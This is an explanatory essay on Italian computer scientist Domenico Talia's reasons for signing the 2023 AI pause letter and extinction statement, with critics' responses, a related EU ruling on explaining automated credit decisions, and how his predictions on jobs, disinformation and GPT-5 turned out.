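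The judges ruled that handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to contest the decision. Complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The agency could do this for the nurse without understanding its own model. It would rerun her file with one late payment instead of two, and her score might rise from 580 to 625. It might then find that another €300 of monthly income makes almost no difference. She would learn that she was refused the loan because of the late payments, and if one of them is a mistake, she has grounds to contest it.

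The Court also limited agencies' use of trade secrecy as a defence. A company that believes disclosure would reveal its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot dictate that trade secrets always take priority.

This answer to the objection is workable but has weaknesses. Hundreds of small changes might have altered the result, and a company can choose to report the least embarrassing one. The explanation also describes the model's decision without showing whether it was justified. If the second run shows that the nurse would have got the loan with a different postcode, she knows what counted against her, but Talia's principle would also require the bank to defend its use of postcodes.

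## What did Talia fear from ChatGPT, and why did he sign two public warnings?

Talia feared that companies were releasing chatbots before anyone, including their makers, understood them or could control what they told people. In March 2023 he signed a call to pause the training of more powerful models, and about two months later he signed a warning about human extinction. The reasons he gave for signing the second concern what some people might do to others with AI and have little to do with extinction.

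### The call for a pause

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter asked the laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

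The signatories also wanted new regulators, ways to tell synthetic material from real, and liability for harm caused by AI. They objected to leaving decisions about automation and the future of civilisation to "unelected tech leaders". Talia had already written about responsibility for software and about the power of a few companies, so much of the letter would have been familiar to him.

Two copies of the signatory list from that time, Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) and Machine Learning Times' *Breaking News*, name Talia as a professor at the University of Calabria. Pranksters had added some false names to the early list, so the stronger evidence is that he told a newspaper why he signed.

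### What he told *la Repubblica*

Talia told Rociola that nobody can stop innovation but that this was "an exceptional case". He said that even the people who create these technologies are unclear about what they can do. He thought everything was happening too fast, and that an even more powerful GPT-5 might be ready within a few months. He expected the technology to change the work of hundreds of millions of people, especially those in intellectual jobs.

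His point about the makers follows from how they build a language model. The model learns from text instead of following written rules, so nobody programs in the ability to translate a dialect or write a convincing fraudulent email. The company has to test the model to find out what it can do, and may sell it before anyone has discovered everything.

Talia also feared that the tools would get out of control and that people would not understand why they do certain things. He asked who controls the answers, and who can prevent chatbots from spreading disinformation, perhaps in particularly sensitive communities. Developers have some control. They can train a model further so that it is more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred when rating samples, and they can add standing instructions and filters. But these methods don't guarantee a good answer to a question that nobody tested.

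The article's most alarming lines come from the reporter, Rociola, who writes that chatbots talk to people "without ethical principles", that the effects of stronger versions could be devastating, and that this is a matter of months or perhaps weeks. The line under the headline includes a quotation saying that the technology could escape its creators' control. Talia's quoted words in the article are close to this but not the same.

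Rociola also wrongly writes that the letter asked for a halt to the training of GPT-4, which was already on sale. The signatories wanted to stop work on its successors. The Future of Life Institute confirmed this two days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which rule out any ban on products already on the market.

The pause Talia called for did not fully match his reasons for signing. A six-month halt to training larger models would not have changed the existing ChatGPT, which could still confidently tell a teenager something false about a vaccine. Italy's data protection authority came closer to addressing his complaint the day after the interview, when it used existing law, the GDPR, to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy and restored it in late April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and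 a way for people to object to the use of their data.

### An appeal to companies that look only to Wall Street

Talia told Rociola the problem was that the large private companies "have interests only in Wall Street". He said the appeal was addressed to these companies and came from entrepreneurs like them as well as academics.

Asking companies to pause is an odd strategy if Talia is right about their motives. A company that cares only about its share price will not give up a six-month lead because a professor asks it to. A well-meaning company that paused alone would also achieve little, since its rivals would carry on. The letter allowed for this by calling for a pause that included "all key actors" and by asking governments to step in if companies would not pause. The request for government action fits Talia's view of the companies much better, but he does not mention it in the words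 Rociola quotes.

Other signatories also had doubts. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray that he had signed on the first day but was unsure whether a real pause was feasible. When Juan Carlos De Martin posted the letter to the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, in a thread titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, one subscriber asked whether he was the only pessimist about stopping the race. Another was inclined to sign for reasons close to Talia's, namely that people were already misusing these systems and that some of their properties "emerge" without being foreseen.

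### The warning about extinction

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The official list of signatories includes "Domenico Talia, Professor of Computer Engineering, University of Calabria". The Center checked signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

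Talia explained his signature to TGCOM24, in a passage that survives at TecnoAndroid. He called recent AI technologies "formidable" and said they can perform very complex tasks that only humans could do before. Because they are so powerful, they could harm "part of the human race" if people used them in any of four ways:

- to manipulate information on a global scale;
- to take unchecked decisions with social consequences;
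- to create or guide robot soldiers or military infrastructure;
- to replace human workers on a large scale.

He thought the concrete possibility of these scenarios was reason enough to sign and so warn all citizens.

Every item on this list is something that people do with AI, such as a government sending robot soldiers or an employer dismissing staff. Talia does not describe a machine that pursues its own aims, and "part of the human race" falls well short of extinction. He had spoken in March of tools getting out of control, so he did not dismiss that danger, but he left it out when explaining why he signed a statement that many readers took to be about it.

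The statement does not specify how extinction might happen, and a war fought with autonomous weapons could be one route. But in a press release from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, director Dan Hendrycks listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and separately warned that future AIs could threaten human existence. Talia's four dangers mostly belong with the immediate risks, so he seems to have treated the statement as a general alarm. TecnoAndroid went further and described the statement as a warning about the lack of regulation, which its one sentence does not mention.

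The law offers uneven protection against the four dangers. European rules on automated decisions apply directly to the second, but the AI Act does not cover the robot soldiers because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Which criticisms apply to Talia?

Some researchers whose work the pause letter cited objected to it. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said that ignoring present harms was a privilege "some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that AI could worsen risks such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term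 risks deserve attention, and that citing a paper does not mean its authors endorse the letter.

Mitchell's first point is a fair criticism of the text Talia signed. Her second point hardly applies to his reasons, since he talked about disinformation and jobs. Dori-Hacohen's argument supports him, because she also starts from how people use the AI they already have. She later signed the extinction statement herself.

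Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, were more critical of claims like Talia's. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks but thought the letter misdescribed each of them. On disinformation, they argued that writing false stories is already easy and getting people to see them is hard, so making the writing easier changes little. They saw a greater danger in people trusting plausible answers too much. The news site CNET, for example, used an automated tool to draft 77 articles on personal finance and later found errors in 41 of them.

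This counts against the fear of global manipulation that Talia expressed in May, because he does not explain how the false material would reach its readers. It counts much less against what he said in March, because a chatbot's false answers go directly to the people who consult it, and over-reliance makes those answers dangerous.

On work, Narayanan and Kapoor said a model's success in human exams is weak evidence of its usefulness, and that the letter exaggerated what the models could do. They expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies instead, for example when firms train image generators on artists' work without paying for it. The charge of exaggeration has not held up well, because AI agents now often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their prediction about power is close to Talia's own views.

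They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology, because a language model comparable to GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred rules on product safety and consumer protection, with different measures for a search engine and a medical assistant. That approach suits Talia's demand for accountability better than a pause does, because it makes someone responsible to users who get bad answers.

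In *Re: Un'alternativa a Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an Italian critic on the Nexa list argued that, instead of a slowdown, governments should pay for computing power so that public researchers could keep up with private firms and try approaches that the firms neglect. This proposal addresses Talia's worry about private control more directly than a pause, which would have left the same companies in the lead, but it does not address his complaint that everything was moving too fast.

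The extinction statement drew a different criticism, that it was hypocritical. In L'Indipendente's *L'ipocrisia del «rischio di estinzione» denunciato dai boss dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Walter Ferri pointed out that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called for new rules while complaining about the AI Act. Ferri thought talk of extinction implied that today's products were sound, and that it distracted lawmakers from an oligopoly that could one day redefine what the public gets to read. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) similarly held, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

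Ferri aims his accusation at company heads, and it does not fit a professor in Calabria, even one with a share in a data start-up. Talia also shares much of the concern behind it, since he too fears a small elite with power over information. But by signing, he added an independent academic's name to a list that included Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most people saw the sentence about extinction, but few will have read his explanation. If Ferri is right that the sentence helped the companies, Talia helped them too, whatever his reasons.

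### How his expectations turned out

The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no pause took place. Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that March and presented it to the public in July. Talia was wrong to expect GPT-5 within a few months. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training it, and the company released it on 7 August 2025, more than two years after Talia's interview. Rival companies released many new models in the meantime, however, so his impression of a race was sound.

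Talia made two predictions about work. In March he said that AI would *change* hundreds of millions of jobs, and this looks right. In Gallup's surveys of US employees, a growing share use AI at work at least occasionally, though far fewer use it every day. But occasional use may change a job very little, and the surveys cover only one country.

In May he listed the large-scale *replacement* of workers as a possibility, but the evidence for that is more limited. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is consistent with companies using AI in place of beginners, but it is not yet the mass replacement that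 Talia feared, and the data stop in mid-2025.

Talia was more right about chatbots' own errors than about their use for propaganda. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers from four leading assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, often with the sources. OpenAI's 2025 reports on misuse describe covert campaigns that used ChatGPT to write political posts, most of which attracted few real readers. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and sees only what happens on its own service, but the conclusion agrees with what Narayanan and Kapoor had argued about distribution.

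Company heads did ask for regulation. On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after Talia's interview, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. This is evidence against Talia's claim that the companies care only about Wall Street, but it is not conclusive, because licensing could also protect established firms from new competitors.

### Since 2023

The November 2023 letter on the AI Act is the last text on generative AI that Talia is known to have backed. It fits his reasons better than either of the earlier appeals, because both the letter and his reasons concerned products already in use.

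In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further than a six-month pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts more than 134,000 signatures, but it is unclear whether Talia's is among them.

Italian academics have circulated an appeal with a very different emphasis. De Martin (2026) told the Nexa list about it in May, in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist in Rome, is one of its promoters. The signatories want the public to know what generative AI is and is not. They argue that when such systems seem to reason, they are combining patterns learned from data, and when they seem to know something, they are producing the output that best fits the context, with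 no direct access to the world.

Other subscribers disputed this at once. Guido Vetere replied to De Martin that current products do more than predict the next fragment of text, because they also use tools and work in repeated cycles. Another subscriber, Beppe (2026), objected that nobody had defined understanding "in the human sense", and that one counterexample would refute the idea that models only reorganise information already in their data. That idea is hard to defend, because by the end of 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

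It is not known whether Talia signed the May 2026 letter. He might well have welcomed its aim, since he wants the public to understand algorithms and has spent years explaining them. But the letter emphasizes what the systems lack, whereas in 2023 he called them formidable and said he was alarmed because of their power.
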